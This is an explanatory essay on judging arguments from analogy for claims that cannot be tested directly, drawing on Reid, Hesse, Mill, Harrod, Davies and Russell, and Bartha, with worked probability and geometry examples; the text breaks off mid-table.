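# How to evaluate arguments from analogy for claims that cannot be tested directly

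## What is an argument from analogy, and when is it needed?

In an argument from analogy, a person infers that because one case has some feature, a similar but less well-known case may well have it too. Doctors reason this way when they prescribe a drug that helped other patients, and judges do when they extend an old ruling to a new dispute. Such an argument never proves its conclusion, since two things can be alike in many ways and still differ in the one that matters. People rely on it most when they have little other evidence, as with the remote past or a machine that nobody has built yet.

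Philosophers often illustrate arguments from analogy with one by the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who compared the Earth with Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). Like the Earth, these planets all orbit the sun, get their light from it and move under the same law of gravitation. Several rotate on an axis, so they must have day and night, and some have moons. Reid thought it "not unreasonable to think" that these planets might also be home to living creatures, but he claimed only "some probability" for the idea.

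### Reid's argument in two columns

In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse began to set out such arguments in tables, with a column for each case and matching features side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) puts Reid's argument in her layout and limits it to Mars. The version here adds a difference, an open question and a column of labels.

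| Earth (source) | Mars (target) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun | Positive analogy |
| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis | Positive analogy |
| Moves under gravity | Moves under gravity | Positive analogy |
| Has a moon | Has two moons | Positive analogy (since 1877) |
| Orbit takes about 365 days | Orbit takes about 687 days | Negative analogy |
| Has liquid water on its surface | Unknown in 1785 | Neutral analogy |
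| Supports life | May support life | Projected feature |

An argument from analogy starts from a better-known case, the source, and draws a conclusion about another case, the target. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the two, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton traces both terms to John Maynard Keynes. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source that the target is not known to have or lack. It includes the projected feature, which the arguer concludes the target has.

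A row's label can change as people learn more. Reid said that only "some" of the planets had moons, and he could not have meant Mars, because astronomers did not find its two moons until 1877. In 1785 that row belonged to the neutral analogy. Because the table records what people knew at a given date, an argument that was fair on the knowledge of its day can later become better or worse even if its wording stays the same.

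Without the planets, the form of the argument is short:

1. The source and the target share certain known features.
2. The source has a further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

Both good and bad arguments have this form. Norton gives two examples from the history of astronomy. Galileo saw shadows on the moon that were shaped and moved like those of mountains on Earth, and he concluded, rightly, that the moon has mountains. He also found depressions there that look like sea beds, from which one could argue in the same way that the moon has seas, but the depressions contain no water. Both arguments have the same form, source (Earth) and target (the moon), but only the first has a true conclusion.

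The bare form leaves out how features are related within each case. Hesse called the similarity or difference between a feature of the source and a feature of the target, compared across a row, a horizontal relation. A vertical relation runs down a column and links features within one case, usually as cause and effect. Her simplest table, which Bartha (2015) reprints in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, concerns whether there are humans on the moon. Its three rows show that the Earth and the moon are both spherical, that the Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none, and that the Earth has humans, with a question mark for the moon.

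Reading across the rows shows one likeness and one difference, but not which matters more. Reading down the Earth's column shows how each property relates to human life. Humans need air to breathe but don't depend in any such direct way on the ground being round, so the missing atmosphere matters far more than the shared shape. Reid's argument is weak here because he listed what the planets have in common with the Earth but said almost nothing about which of those things living creatures depend on.

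### Explaining, suggesting, supporting

Some analogies illustrate a claim without being part of an argument for it. A physics teacher may tell a class that current in a wire behaves like water in a pipe, with voltage in the place of pressure. The law that connects voltage and current rests on measurements, and the comparison with water only makes it easier to picture. If a pupil objects that a cut wire does not drip, the objection shows a flaw in the illustration but gives no reason to doubt the law.

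Other analogies supply an idea to try. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) call these generative in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine*, and give an example from the physicist George Gamow. After Watson and Crick published their model of DNA in 1953, Gamow proposed to treat the link between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem. The problem was to work out how a text in a four-letter alphabet (the DNA bases) translates into a text in a twenty-letter alphabet (the amino acids). Biologists could now write down possible codes and test them on the computers of the day, but the analogy gave them no reason to believe in any particular code.

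Suggestions of this sort can also lead nowhere, as did Lord Kelvin's proposal in the 1860s to treat atoms as vortices. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that such failures are rarely published, because scientists tend to drop an unproductive idea without writing it up. Since the successes did get into the textbooks, there is some reason to doubt the claim, common among admirers of analogy, that it has an excellent record as a guide to discovery.

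In an argument from analogy, the comparison is itself the reason to believe something. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Without the comparison with morphine, he would have had no grounds to expect a painkiller. The question of how strongly an analogy supports a conclusion arises only when somebody uses it in this way.

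Reid also knew of a defensive version, and admired Bishop Butler's use of it in theology. When critics objected to a religious doctrine, Butler looked for something in the known course of nature to which the same objection would apply equally. If he found it, the objection had no weight. This kind of argument removes a reason for disbelief, but the doctrine still needs positive evidence from elsewhere.

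One comparison often does several of these jobs, and people switch between them without noticing. For years some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the light that atoms give off for the patterns of a vibrating body. The comparison guided their search and also made their guesses seem more credible. Quantum theory later explained the same light in an entirely different way. A rough check is to ask what would be left of a claim if the comparison turned out to be poor. If other evidence would still support the claim, the analogy was an illustration. If the claim would survive as an untested idea, the analogy was a suggestion. If there would no longer be any reason to believe the claim, the analogy was serving as the argument for it.

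### Probable, or worth investigating

People use arguments from analogy to support two different conclusions, which are often confused. The first is that a claim is probable to some degree. John Stuart Mill had this in mind when he wrote that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The second is that the claim deserves investigation, which takes more than nobody being able to rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens this to passing an initial screening.

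In 1769, Joseph Priestley used an analogy with gravity to identify a law of electricity worth investigating. A charged hollow sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself. Gravity also cancels out inside a hollow shell of uniform density, and it weakens with the square of the distance. Priestley suggested that electrical force weakens in the same way. A great many other laws were compatible with what people knew then, and his analogy was meant to single out this one for investigation, not to establish whether it was 20% or 40% probable.

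Bartha has defended this modest reading with the example of a woman looking for a used car, which Easwaran works through in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). The woman is still considering one car when she hears of another that shares some of the features she cares about and, as far as she knows, differs in none of them. It would be unreasonable for her to rule out the second car, though she has no reason yet to think it a good buy. On this view, it would likewise be unreasonable to rule out a hypothesis that resembles a live one in relevant respects and has no known relevant difference from it, but the analogy does not confirm the hypothesis.

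It helps to keep the word "plausible" for claims that deserve investigation and "probable" for degrees of belief, because an unlikely claim can deserve investigation and a likely one may not. An engineer who thinks there is a 2% chance of a crack in a bridge should inspect it, but a 70% chance that a stranger had toast for breakfast is not worth investigating. Darwin used both ideas in 1860, when he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable in "some very slight degree". That was enough for him to take up the hypothesis and see how many facts it explained, and he expected the rest of its support to come from those facts (though some historians read his reasoning differently).

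Calling a claim worth investigating, however, helps only people who can investigate it. Easwaran remarks that a shopper with little time for research may choose the car she knows more about, whereas mathematicians and scientists can usually keep investigating both options. When nobody can check a claim directly, the arguer must either find an indirect test or defend a degree of probability, which is much harder than showing that the claim is worth investigating.

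### Why some claims escape testing

A weak analogy does little harm when a claim can readily be tested, because the result will soon replace it. Priestley's law was untested but testable when he proposed it, and so was Benjamin Franklin's 1749 idea that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. Franklin listed a dozen similarities between lightning and the electrical fluid and ended, "Let the experiment be made." The harder cases are claims that something prevents us from testing, and these obstacles differ in how long they last.

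Some claims cannot be tested directly because they are about past events. Archaeologists have found odd marks on the necks of clay pots made by the Moche, an ancient people of Peru. Potters in Peru today mark their pots in this way to pick out their own from a shared kiln, so Moche potters probably did the same. Nobody can ever watch a Moche potter at work, but the work may have left traces. A buried kiln with the pots still stacked by mark, for example, would be strong evidence. Archaeologists disagree about whether analogy is ever the only way to learn about past events like these.

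Other things exist now but lie out of reach. In his preface, modernised in Jonathan Bennett's *Preliminary* (2006), Reid observed that astronomers had worked out the order, distances and motions of the planets with great accuracy but had no means of acting on them. They also could not observe what lived there. Spacecraft later removed that barrier for Mars, but no better instrument would remove it for the inside of a black hole, because according to general relativity no signal can get out. When something is out of reach, it therefore helps to ask whether the obstacle is engineering or physical law.

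Sometimes people could test a claim directly but should not, or will not. Reid mentions that ancient anatomists seldom dissected human bodies and worked instead on the four-footed animals they believed closest to us. The barrier was largely custom, and when that changed, their successors dissected human bodies and found many mistakes in the earlier work. With meperidine, researchers overcame the barrier to human testing gradually, moving from mice to rats, rabbits and dogs, and eventually to human patients, in whom the drug did relieve pain. But researchers can proceed this way only when the animal results are favorable. If a substance poisons every rat that swallows it, a human trial becomes harder to justify ethically, and we have to rely permanently on the analogy between rats and people.

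Claims about things that do not exist yet also cannot be tested directly. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure from the flow of water through a system of pipes, because the same equations describe both. Forecasts about AI systems more capable than any now in operation are also about things that do not exist yet, but usually there are no shared equations to rely on. These claims can be tested once the thing is built, but people need the forecast before then, to decide whether or how to build it.

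A claim can also be impossible to test directly for two reasons at once. For example, we cannot observe how survivors would behave after a large nuclear war, because no such war has happened and it would be unethical to stage one.

### Probability, odds and the likelihood ratio

For conclusions about how probable a claim is, a little arithmetic is useful. Probability runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on the claim:

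likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

To take account of the evidence, multiply the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures for a case like Schaumann's, that 20 in every 100 compounds of a certain family relieve pain, so the odds that any one of them does are 1 to 4. Suppose also that 60% of the painkillers make a mouse's tail curl and that 10% of the other compounds do. The likelihood ratio of a curled tail is then 60 ÷ 10, or 6. Multiplying the original odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, a probability of 0.6. Counting gives the same answer. Of the 100 compounds, 12 painkillers and 8 others curl tails, so 12 of the 20 tail-curlers are painkillers.

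A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. Every planet of the sun goes round the sun, whether or not it is inhabited, so that likeness between Mars and the Earth has a ratio of 1. The ratios for two pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, learning one piece would not change how much they expected the other. With drugs, researchers can estimate the starting odds and the ratio from past trials. There is no similar record of which planets are inhabited, so in a case like Reid's both figures are matters of judgement. Writing them down still helps two people who disagree find out which figure they disagree about.

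## When is counting likenesses and differences enough?

When nobody has good figures for the starting odds or the likelihood ratio, people usually judge an analogy by rules of thumb, which are much the same across logic textbooks. In *Evaluation of Analogical Arguments*, Eldred (2024) illustrates her rules with a student named Alice, who has taken four philosophy courses, earned an A in each and signed up for another. From the earlier courses (the source cases), one might predict an A in the new course (the target). Eldred changes one detail at a time and asks whether each change strengthens or weakens the prediction.

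| Guideline | Change to Alice's case | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| More likenesses strengthen it | All five courses cover the philosophy of religion | Stronger |
| More differences weaken it | The earlier courses were on the philosophy of mind, and the new one is on ancient Greek philosophy | Weaker |
| Only relevant features count | All five courses meet in the same building | No change |
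| A weaker conclusion is easier to support | The prediction is only that Alice will pass | Stronger |
| More source cases strengthen it | Alice has twelve earlier A's instead of four | Stronger |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar list and adds that an analogy is weaker the less people know about the source and the target. Someone who knows only that the new course is in philosophy should be less confident about Alice than someone who has read the syllabus and found nothing unusual in it.

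The guideline about relevance matters most, because it settles which features to count at all, and in which direction. Suppose that a teaching assistant who happens to be Alice's boyfriend will teach the new course. That is a difference from the earlier courses, and yet it makes another A more likely. Textbook authors offer little help in recognising relevance. Philosophy Pages' *Analogy* has a buyer choose a car because three friends are delighted with theirs. It treats the day of the week on which the friends bought their cars as irrelevant, but concedes that one can always make up a story in which it matters. (Perhaps the dealer's one careful mechanic works on Tuesdays.)

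The guidelines also hold only when other things are equal, and in real arguments they seldom are. Reid's argument for life on other planets meets one guideline by drawing a weak conclusion, but breaks another because he knew almost nothing about the conditions there. Susan Stebbing, a philosopher writing in 1933, gave more weight to the weak conclusion and called the argument "suggestive". Mill gave more weight to the ignorance and dismissed it. The guidelines include no rule for weighing one against the other, so neither philosopher could use them to show that the other was wrong. They may also have been asking different questions, Stebbing whether life on other planets was plausible and Mill whether it was probable.

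### Mill's rule and Harrod's urn

Mill did propose a way to get a number out of such comparisons. He thought of an argument from analogy as a contest between known agreements and known differences, and let the proportion decide. If two things agree in 9 of their 10 known properties, the odds are nine to one, a probability of 0.9, that they will agree in the next one. As a formula:

probability of the projected feature = likenesses ÷ (likenesses + differences)

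Mill was thinking of cases like that of a botanist who finds a new plant that matches a familiar one in most of the properties she has examined. She can expect the properties she hasn't examined to match about as often. But he applied the rule only where people already know a good deal about both things. Botanists know a lot about plants, whereas astronomers knew only a tiny part of what there was to know about the other planets. Mill therefore gave almost no weight to arguments like Reid's, however well the known features matched.

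In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod argued that the proportion of known features that are shared is a guide to the unknown ones because the known features can be treated as a random sample. In this picture, a very large urn holds one ball for every feature of the source, white if the target shares the feature and black if it does not. The known features are the balls drawn so far, and the projected feature is a ball still in the urn.

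Suppose that nine of the first ten balls are white. If only half the balls in the urn were white, all 1,024 possible colour sequences would be equally likely. Ten of those sequences have exactly one black ball and one has none, so the chance of drawing at least nine white balls would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. If 90% of the balls were white, the chance would be about 74%. So this result is much easier to explain if most of the balls in the urn are white, in which case the next one probably is too. The size of the sample also matters. Two white balls out of two would be weaker evidence, even though the proportion is higher, because a half-white urn would produce that result one time in four.

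Harrod's version is an improvement because it makes explicit two conditions that Mill's rule needs, though neither usually holds. There must be a definite collection of features to draw from, and people must have learned about some of them in a way that did not favour likenesses over differences.

### How the same facts can give different scores

Unlike an urn of balls, a planet has no definite number of features to count, so the result of Mill's rule can change even when nobody has learned anything new about the planets being compared. Suppose somebody lists six likenesses and four differences between the Earth and another planet. Mill's rule gives 6 out of 10, or 0.6. Two of the likenesses are that both planets turn on an axis and that both are subject to gravity. An advocate of the analogy could replace the first with three entries (both planets have day and night, poles and an equator)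 and the second with three more (the sun holds both in orbit, both pull on their neighbours and both keep loose stones on the ground). There are now ten likenesses and four differences, and the rule gives 10 out of 14, or 0.71. A critic could instead keep the original six likenesses and split each of the four differences into three, which gives 6 out of 18, or 0.33.

A count should include only features that can vary separately. Anything that rotates has poles and an equator, so these should not add to the count once rotation is included. The same caution applies to multiplying likelihood ratios. But people can follow this rule only if they know which features depend on which others. That is easy to know for rotation and poles, but very hard for the climate, chemistry and geology of a planet nobody has visited. Anyone who knew that much about the planet would have better evidence than a count.

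The other condition, a fair sample, fails because whoever makes the argument also chooses which features to list. An advocate tends to mention likenesses and a critic tends to mention differences, and neither has to say anything false. Suppose two things match on 50 of the 100 features that people have checked. An advocate who reports nine of the matches and one of the differences gets a score of 0.9, while a critic who reports one match and nine differences gets 0.1. It helps if both sides agree on the list before anyone looks up the answers, though few arguments from analogy begin that way.

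Even an honest list can be a biased sample, because some features are easier to observe than others. Reid knew about the planets' orbits, sunlight, rotation and moons because astronomers can see these through a telescope or work them out from motions. He had no comparable way to learn about soil or air. This bias also explains what is right in Mill's objection. In a random sample, the number of unknown features would hardly matter, just as a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate for a country of 50 million people as for one of 5 million. But Reid's sample consisted of features that can be detected from very far away, and there is no reason to expect the rest to be like them. That was a bigger problem than the sample being a small share of the whole.

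### Likenesses that support nothing

Suppose that somebody solved both problems and had a fair, agreed list. A high score could still be worthless, as the philosopher Peter Achinstein showed in 1964 with a comparison between swans and line segments. Take the relation "has the same colour as" among swans and the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. The two relations have three logical properties in common:

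- Every swan has the same colour as itself, and every segment is congruent with itself.
- If one swan has the same colour as another, the other has the same colour as it, and likewise for congruent segments.
- If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and again the same goes for congruent segments.

Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude by analogy that congruent line segments tend to do so too. Swans form flocks because of how they live, not because of the three logical properties. Yet if we list only those properties, all three match, and Mill's formula would make the conclusion certain. Mill's defence is that he excluded likenesses known to be irrelevant. But then people have to judge relevance before they start counting, and that judgement is most of the task of evaluating the analogy.

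Davies and Russell argue in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* that no measure of overall similarity can be enough, even one that gives more weight to important features. Someone who examines a red robin might notice that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak has a scratch. She can reasonably expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have a scratch. Both predictions compare the same two birds, so any measure of overall similarity must give them the same score. The predictions differ only in which feature she projects from the first bird to the second, and the measure leaves that out.

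*Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies 1988) describes a program by Patrick Winston that counted the matching attributes of two cases and, if there were enough, copied a further attribute from one case to the other. Davies accepts that counting can be a useful rough method when nothing better is available. But he points out that if one child is called Skippy, it doesn't follow that another is too, however closely they resemble each other. If they have a similar build, though, they may well wear the same size of shirt, because build affects shirt size.

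### When people know which features matter

Sometimes people already know which likenesses a conclusion requires, so they only have to check whether the two cases share them. Davies mentions the toll on the Golden Gate Bridge. A driver might assume that either every car leaving San Francisco by the bridge has to pay or none does, without knowing which. She then needs to hear from only one other driver who has crossed that way to work out whether she will have to pay.

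Davies and Russell call this kind of background knowledge a determination rule. It lists a set of features that together fix some further feature:

Q = F(P1, ..., Pm)

Here Q is the projected feature, P1 to Pm are the features that determine it, and F is whatever relation leads from them to Q. A person can know that F exists without being able to write it down.

Their main example concerns two used cars. Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang GLX hatchback with a V6 engine, in good condition, and John's car is worth about $3,500. Bob has no price guide and could not calculate what his own car is worth. He does know what sort of thing the price depends on, and can reason as follows:

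1. The make, model, design, engine, condition and year of a car together fix its value.
2. Bob's car and John's car agree in all six.
3. Therefore the two cars have the same value.
4. John's car is worth about $3,500.
5. Therefore Bob's car is worth about $3,500.

If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well, whereas arguments from analogy usually give much weaker support. Bob still needs the example of John's car, because the determination rule alone doesn't tell him the price. That one example gives him the price of every car that fits the same description. But if John's car is red, Bob can infer nothing about the colour of his own, because none of the six features determines a car's colour.

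This is a checklist rather than a score, so every item on it has to match. Suppose Bob's Mustang matches John's in everything except condition, because Bob has driven it into a lake. The cars still agree in five features out of six, or 83%, but Bob's may be worth only its scrap metal. Finding ten more likenesses outside the list would not help his case.

A case that shares fewer features with the target can even be the better source. Davies and Russell imagine a program that has to infer Jack's native language. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe, who speaks Italian, is Italian, male and six feet tall. Jill, who speaks English, is British, female and five feet ten. Giuseppe matches Jack on two of the three features and Jill matches him on one, so a program that counted matches would infer that Jack's native language is Italian. Given the rule that nationality determines native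 language (except for the Swiss), the program ignores sex and height, uses Jill as the source and infers that Jack's native language is English.

### Where do determination rules come from?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the analogy it is meant to support. Researchers who test a drug on animals don't have a complete list of the features that determine its effects, and they run the tests partly to catch reactions that no theory predicted. Schaumann could not have listed the chemical properties that make a compound relieve pain. If he had needed such a list to argue from morphine to meperidine, he would have had to solve a harder problem than the one he started with. Davies and Russell suggest that people could derive determination rules from other known facts or estimate them from past cases, but they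 describe this as work still to do.

The Encyclopedia's version of the used-car example lists mileage, colour and accident history among the features that determine a car's value. Davies and Russell name none of these, though "condition" might cover some of them. If a list can omit a used car's mileage, a list for something less familiar could easily omit something important. Adding doubtful features does no harm to the logic, but the more features a list has, the harder it is to find a source that matches the target on all of them, and with a long enough list no two cars match.

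The objection defeats determination rules as a general justification for analogy. It has less force where people can check a rule on cases other than the target. People sell thousands of used cars, and if two cars match on everything in the list but one sells for $3,500 and the other for $1,200, the list is missing something. Bob can rely on the record of those sales without knowing the price of his own car. For a claim about a unique event, or about a kind of thing that nobody has observed, there may be no such record.

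Even then, it helps to write down the rule that an argument would need. Reid would have needed something like "whether a planet has life depends only on its orbit, its light, its rotation, its moons and its gravity". Few people would accept this rule once it was written out, because it omits air, water and temperature. Writing out the rule shows what knowledge is missing, but does not supply it. Hesse and Bartha, among others, have tried to explain what makes a likeness relevant when no complete list of factors is available.

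### Members of a well-studied kind

Most useful regularities have exceptions. Nationality is a good guide to native language, but not in Switzerland, India or Canada. Davies therefore proposes a statistical version of the determination rule, called uniformity, which measures how often things that agree in one respect also agree in another.

In his example, a traveller on a desert island sees a green bird of an unfamiliar species, the "shreeble". How confident should she be that the next shreeble will be green too? She knows ten other species. In each of nine, nearly all the birds are the same colour. The tenth, the "variabirds", varies widely in colour and is by far the most common.

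Suppose two birds of the same species match in colour 95% of the time in each of the nine uniform species and 20% of the time among variabirds. If the traveller averages over species, she gets (9 × 0.95 + 0.20) ÷ 10, or about 0.88. If she instead pools all the pairs she has seen, nine in ten of which were variabirds, she gets 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.20, or about 0.28. Davies argues for the average over species, because she is asking about a new species and seeing many variabirds gives her little evidence about that. He would also give more weight to the species she has observed more thoroughly.

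This is also counting, but it avoids much of what is wrong with Mill's rule. The traveller has chosen one question, about colour, and counts the answers for other species. She doesn't have to decide how many features a bird has, and splitting a feature in two would change nothing. She still has to assume that shreebles are a fairly typical species and that her ten species are not a misleading selection. Mill's best example, the newly discovered plant or animal, is convincing for a similar reason. Biologists have examined so many species that they know which features tend to be constant within a species and which vary between individuals. Reid could observe the inhabitants of only one planet, so he could not estimate how uniform planets are in this respect.

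### When a test will soon follow

Franklin had neither a determination rule nor a well-studied kind to rely on when he argued that pointed rods would attract lightning, as they attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. He listed twelve likenesses between the two. Both gave light, and the light had the same colour. They moved swiftly and in a crooked path, passed through metals, made a crack or noise, and could exist in water or ice. They could also tear apart the bodies they went through, kill animals, melt metals and set fire to flammable substances, and they left a smell of sulphur.

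Franklin's argument has all the faults of counting described above. Giving light and the colour of that light could easily be one entry. Melting metals and starting fires may both be effects of the same heat. Franklin chose the list himself, and it contains no differences, so Mill's formula would give a probability of 1, which is too high. He also knew of no causal connection between any of the twelve features and the attraction to points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless considers the argument plausible, because so many features had gone together in every respect Franklin could compare.

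Franklin's argument was good enough because he used it to ask for an experiment, and for that he needed only a rough idea of the probability. Suppose that a trial takes 1 unit of money and effort, and that a rod that protects buildings would be worth 100. The trial is then worth making if the chance of success is above 1%. That decision is the same whether Franklin's twelve likenesses justified a probability of 30% or 90%, and splitting or merging a few entries on the list wouldn't change it. If he was wrong, the experiment would show it, though anyone standing beside a metal rod in a thunderstorm would need to take precautions.

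Someone who proposed to store gunpowder under an untested lightning rod because of the same twelve likenesses would have needed a much better argument, since he would have discovered a mistake only when the building blew up. Whether the probability was 0.3 or 0.9 would have mattered a great deal to him.

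## What makes a likeness essential rather than accidental?

A likeness is essential if the projected feature depends on it in the source, and accidental if it has no bearing on that feature. We therefore need to know what conclusion the arguer wants to draw before we can tell which likenesses are essential. The owner of the gunpowder needed some reason to think that whatever draws the electrical fluid to a pointed rod is also present in lightning, and a thirteenth likeness alone would have helped him little.

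Whether a likeness is essential depends on what the analogy is used to work out. A battery is like a reservoir in that both store energy and release it to drive other things. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the psychologist Gentner observed in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that the shape is irrelevant to the comparison. She had in mind someone learning what a battery does. If a painter used the amount of paint that covered a round reservoir to work out how much would cover a battery, the cylindrical shape would be essential and the stored energy accidental.

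*Analogical Arguments*, by Macagno, Walton and Tindale, uses the two words differently, calling a similarity essential if it belongs to the definitions of the things compared. It discusses an old argument, recorded by Boethius, that cities should not choose their rulers by lot because nobody chooses a ship's pilot that way. Pilots and rulers are both human beings by definition, but that likeness does not support the conclusion, since jurors are human too and many countries choose them by lot. The argument depends instead on pilots and rulers both needing skill to look after other people. An unskilled pilot is still a pilot, so skill is not part of the definition, and Macagno and colleagues would call this likeness accidental. But because the conclusion depends on it, it is essential in the sense that matters for judging the argument.

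### Hesse's three conditions

Mary Hesse, who introduced the two-column tables, tried to say in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) when an argument from analogy is acceptable in science. Bartha lists her three conditions:

1. **Material analogy.** The source and the target share some observable features.
2. **Causal condition.** The features of the source are linked as cause and effect, in a sense that scientists would accept.
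3. **No essential difference.** Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential feature of the source.

A material analogy is a likeness that people can notice without having a theory of either case. For example, people knew that sound bounces off cliffs and light bounces off mirrors long before they had equations for waves. Hesse contrasted this with a formal analogy, a likeness of mathematical or logical structure only, which she thought useless for prediction. In one of her examples, the same equation describes an acrobat's balance and an elliptical membrane. Achinstein's swans and line segments seem to support her view. But mathematicians often argue by analogy about things that have no observable features. Norton also objects, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, that requiring a material analogy would count against the comparison between gravity and electrical attraction, which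 was fruitful because the two obey laws of the same form.

The causal condition explains why the Moon's lack of air matters more than its round shape to whether there are humans there. But it is too strict for Franklin's argument, which cited no causes, and too lax in other cases. A fish's gills are causally connected with its life under water, and whales live under water too, but they have lungs. Hesse could answer that her third condition rules out this analogy, because anyone who has watched whales come up for air knows of a difference that matters.

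That makes the third condition very important, but Hesse never defined "essential". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her suggestion that a feature is essential if it has a close causal connection with the known likenesses. The problem is that this criterion doesn't mention the conclusion. A rectangle and a box differ in many ways that could be called essential, yet some arguments from rectangles to boxes are very good.

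### Heat as a fluid

Hesse's own example of an essential difference has the same problem. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, many physicists thought of heat as a fluid. Heat runs from hot places to cold ones, much as water runs downhill, and the equations for the two flows have the same form. The amount of water stays the same when it runs from one tank into another, so by analogy heat too would be a substance that cannot be created or destroyed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work and work into heat, so heat is not conserved. Hesse held that the analogy then became unacceptable, because conservation is so central to the theory of fluids.

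Whether a difference between the two things compared is critical depends on what the analogy is for. Suppose a steam engine takes 100 units of heat from its boiler and does 20 units of work. All the water that enters a water wheel at the top leaves at the bottom, so by analogy all 100 units of heat should leave the engine at its cold end. Only 80 do. The prediction assumed that heat is conserved in the engine as water is in the wheel. The failure of conservation is therefore a critical difference, because the engine lacks something that the predicted feature depends on in the water wheel.

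Suppose a builder wants to know how fast a house loses heat through a brick wall. The wall does no work, so once the temperatures have settled, all the heat that enters the warm face leaves by the cold one. Doubling the wall's thickness halves the flow of heat, just as doubling a pipe's length halves the flow of water under the same pressure. The builder can use the fluid model while knowing that heat is not a fluid. Joule's discovery barely affects this argument, although it invalidated the one about engines.

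### Bartha's articulation model

Bartha's own theory, which he calls the articulation model, ties the question of what is essential to the particular argument. The person making the argument has to spell out (articulate) how the projected feature depends on other features of the source. There are three steps:

1. State the link in the source between the projected feature and the features it depends on. The link may be a mechanism, a proof or a statistical pattern.
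2. Extract the features that the link relies on. Bartha calls these critical, and all other features secondary.
3. Check the target. At least one critical feature must be known to be present, and none may be known to be absent.

If an argument passes, its conclusion is plausible, meaning it is worth investigating. Bartha describes the process as a conversation between an enthusiastic advocate and a polite but moderately sceptical critic. The critic has to find a difference that removes something the advocate's link relies on, not just list differences.

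Easwaran describes one of Bartha's examples, which involves drugs called beta-blockers. In animals, adrenaline changes the heart rate by acting on receptors, and beta-blockers affect the heart rate by blocking those receptors. The critical features are the receptors, the action of adrenaline on them and the drug's ability to block them. Researchers knew that adrenaline affects the human heart in the same way, so they had reason to expect that beta-blockers would too. Laboratory animals also have tails and fur, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either. If the drug had not fit human receptors, that would have been a critical difference.

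### Rectangles and boxes

Mathematics offers the clearest case, because a proof shows exactly what a result depends on. A square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. For example, 40 metres of fence can enclose 75 square metres (15 by 5), 96 (12 by 8) or 100 (10 by 10). By analogy, one might conjecture that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area.

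The first step is to state the link in the source, which means proving the result about rectangles. One proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which the mathematics teaching site NRICH sets out for two numbers, for three and for more. The arithmetic mean of two numbers is half their sum, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product. For 2 and 8, these are 5 and 4. As long as neither number is negative, the arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean:

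(x + y)/2 ≥ √(xy)

This is true because (x + y)² − 4xy equals (x − y)², which is never negative. It is zero only when x = y, so the two means are equal only then.

For a rectangle with sides x and y and perimeter P, the proof runs as follows:

1. The perimeter is 2x + 2y = P, so x + y = P/2, and the arithmetic mean of the sides is P/4.
2. The area is xy, so the geometric mean of the sides is the square root of the area.
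3. By the inequality, √(area) ≤ P/4, so the area is at most (P/4)².
4. The two means are equal only when x = y, so only the square reaches this limit.

The second step is to extract the four features that the proof relies on. Fixing the perimeter fixes the sum of certain numbers. The product of those numbers is the area. An inequality limits the product of two numbers once their sum is fixed. Some rectangle makes the numbers equal. The proof does not use the fact that a rectangle has four corners or that it lies flat on the page.

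The third step is to look for counterparts in a box with edges x, y and z. The most obvious matching, of the rectangle's sides with the box's edges, fails because fixing the surface area does not fix the sum of the edges. A cube with edges of 10 and a box measuring 6 by 10 by 15 both have a surface area of 600, but x + y + z is 30 for the cube and 31 for the other box. This would be a critical difference for an advocate who insisted on that matching.

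It works to match the sides of the rectangle with the *faces* of the box. The three different faces have areas xy, yz and zx, and each occurs twice, so the surface area is S = 2(xy + yz + zx). Fixing S therefore fixes the sum of the three areas at S/2 and their arithmetic mean at S/6. Their product is xy × yz × zx = x²y²z², which is the square of the volume V. For three numbers, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product, and the inequality becomes:

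(xy + yz + zx)/3 ≥ ∛(xy × yz × zx)

The left side is S/6 and the right side is V^(2/3). V^(2/3) is therefore at most S/6, so V is at most (S/6)^(3/2). The two sides are equal only when xy = yz = zx, which makes x = y = z, so only the cube reaches the limit. With a surface of 600, the limit is 100^(3/2), or 1,000, which is the volume of the cube. The 6 by 10 by 15 box holds only 900.

| What the rectangle proof relies on | Counterpart in the box | Does it carry over? |
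|---|---|---|
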